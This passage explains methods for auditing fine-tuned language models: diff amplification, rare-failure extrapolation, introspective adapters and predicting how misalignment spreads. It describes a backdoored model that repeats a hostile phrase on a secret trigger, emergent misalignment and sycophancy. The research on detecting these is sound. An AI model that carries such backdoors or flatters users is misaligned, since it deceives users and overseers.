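A low separation score probably means that the information needed to tell when to refuse lies elsewhere or is hard to see at one token, not that it is missing. The two base models scored below 0.7, and Messenger infers that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and harmless content separately. But the final-layer experiments of Chen, Perin and colleagues suggest that a Llama 2 base model's activations already contain enough information to tell when to refuse.

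### Amplifying the difference between two models

For side effects that nobody has named, researchers can exaggerate what fine-tuning did and see what comes out. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company in August 2025, samples each token from

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

where α sets how much to exaggerate. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful opening word from one in a million to one in 10,000, which is a rise of about 4.6 in its logit. With α at 1, amplification adds another 4.6, and the word now opens about one answer in a hundred. With α at 0.3, it opens about one in 2,500. The same exaggeration applies to every later token, so its effects can build up over an answer.

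Unlike KL, the method suits rare behaviour, because it applies the full change in the logit however rare the token is.

Goodfire tested this on a mild form of emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 samples, and amplification with α at 0.3 raised that rate to one in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

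In another test, developers had trained a model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. This worked because the training had also slightly changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts. If a backdoor changed only the responses to prompts containing the trigger, there might be no difference to amplify without it.

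The technique has since spread. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on it, according to the references of Kocher and colleagues. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a version to the 56 models of AuditBench and finds it about as effective as keeping only the strongest direction of the weight update. When the base model is unavailable, a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference.

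#### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Goodfire warns against using amplification to measure how common a behaviour is, since the amplified rate is not the real rate. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) confirms that the two rates have no simple relationship. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, matching the score of a single amplified answer took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples. In one small model, amplification raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching an amplified answer took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for encouraging self-harm.

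The ALE method of Reichherzer and colleagues recovers the real rate by extrapolation. In their main example, fine-tuning had taught Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes securely, and a failure is a plain comparison, whose timing can leak information. Since this fine-tuning made failures rarer, they exaggerate in the opposite direction, from the tuned model through the base model and beyond. On their scale, the tuned model is at −1, the base model is at 0, and higher values make failures more common. The method has three steps:

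1. Sample a few answers at many strengths and measure their KL from the base model. Use it to choose a strength a* where failures are common but haven't levelled off. This needs no labels.
2. Generate about 1,000 answers at that strength and count the failures.
3. Use the token probabilities of the failures to compute s, the slope of the log failure rate, and extend the line to the strength a of the model of interest:

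log P(a) = log P(a*) + (a − a*) · s

At strength 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If s were 1.8, the line would give a failure rate of one in 27,000 for the base model and one in 165,000 for the tuned model. Measuring such low rates by counting failures directly takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

In 37 of 41 tests, which also use a second estimate from the same answers, the estimated rate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. An auditor still has to know in advance which failure to look for and have an automatic way of recognising it.

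In this setting, KL tracked the failure rate surprisingly well. For six fine-tunes of one model, the failure rate under amplification followed nearly the same curve when plotted against KL, over about four orders of magnitude. This is probably because the model completes one short expression, so the choice between the secure and insecure forms accounts for much of what can change. In open conversation, changes among harmless answers would contribute much more to KL than a shift between harmless and harmful ones.

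### Can a tuned model report its own shift?

Auditors could also ask the model how it changed. Goel and colleagues' diff interpretation tuning trains an adapter to answer that question, but only for changes that researchers planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied changes that may not have been intended. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had made for various purposes. Each model answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and a judge scored its compliance from 1 to 5. The true shift was the difference between the fine-tuned model's score and the original model's.

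They then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models not used to train the adapters or the probe.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the commonest training label | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
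| Asking the tuned model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe on its activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Without special training, the models did worse than random guessing. The *delta-aware adapter* did best. At each layer, it receives the original model's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs, while the standard adapter receives only the layer's input. The delta-aware adapter works only for fine-tunes distributed as add-ons to unchanged original weights.

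The most useful comparison is with the method in the second row, which requires no model. On new categories, the delta-aware adapter beat it by 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. A method can also raise its accuracy by favouring the most common label. By macro-F1, which counts the three labels equally, the adapter scored 26.3 for Gemma on new categories, below the 31.3 of random guessing. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so small differences between methods mean little.

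Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that introspection has no clear advantage over a probe for classification, but an adapter can also describe a change in words. In every setting, both adapters wrote much better reports than the untrained models, judged against summaries that another language model had written from the actual answers. Such a report could suggest what to test next, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the test.

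### Predicting in advance or detecting afterwards

The most successful predictor of emergent misalignment so far is a behavioural rate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates followed a straight line after a transformation:

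Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Suppose a is −0.8 and b is 0.6 for medical advice and do-it-yourself advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 21 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent for medicine, the figure would be 49 per cent.

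Models from different families fell on roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects, with an R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 main comparisons. In a fairer test, which fits the line on four models and predicts the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced the side effect mainly by reducing how much the model learned. Changing which layers were updated changed the slope of the line. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were. Measuring only the size of the weight update would not reveal this difference.

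For sycophancy, the two rates were almost equal whichever layers changed. A model trained to flatter users about legal questions became about as sycophantic about finance. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't study broad updates like GPT-4o's, but if the same holds for those, a sycophancy test on almost any subject might have exposed the problem. However, someone has to think of testing for sycophancy, and fitting the line for a new pair of subjects requires first measuring the behaviour in both.

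Amplification can give an early warning of unintended changes. Goodfire tested it on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning, using a prompt that asked the model to say something harmful. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this training and complied in one of 100 afterwards. When the run was 5 per cent complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but with the amplification factor α set to 20, the model complied in one of 25. A developer could have stopped the run at that point. The test covers a single prompt on which the finished model did change, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a large α would raise. Amplifying an early checkpoint from a harmless run would show that.

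Detecting changes after fine-tuning covers more kinds of behaviour than predicting them, because diffing agents, the Activation Difference Lens and crosscoders can find changes that no one thought to predict. But it leaves more to human judgement. The GPT-4o testers who felt that something was wrong had in effect detected the side effect before release, but they had no measured rate to weigh against the good results from the other tests. Once testers can name the behaviour they suspect, a developer can write a test for it, run it on the model before and after the update, and compare the difference with that from a harmless update.
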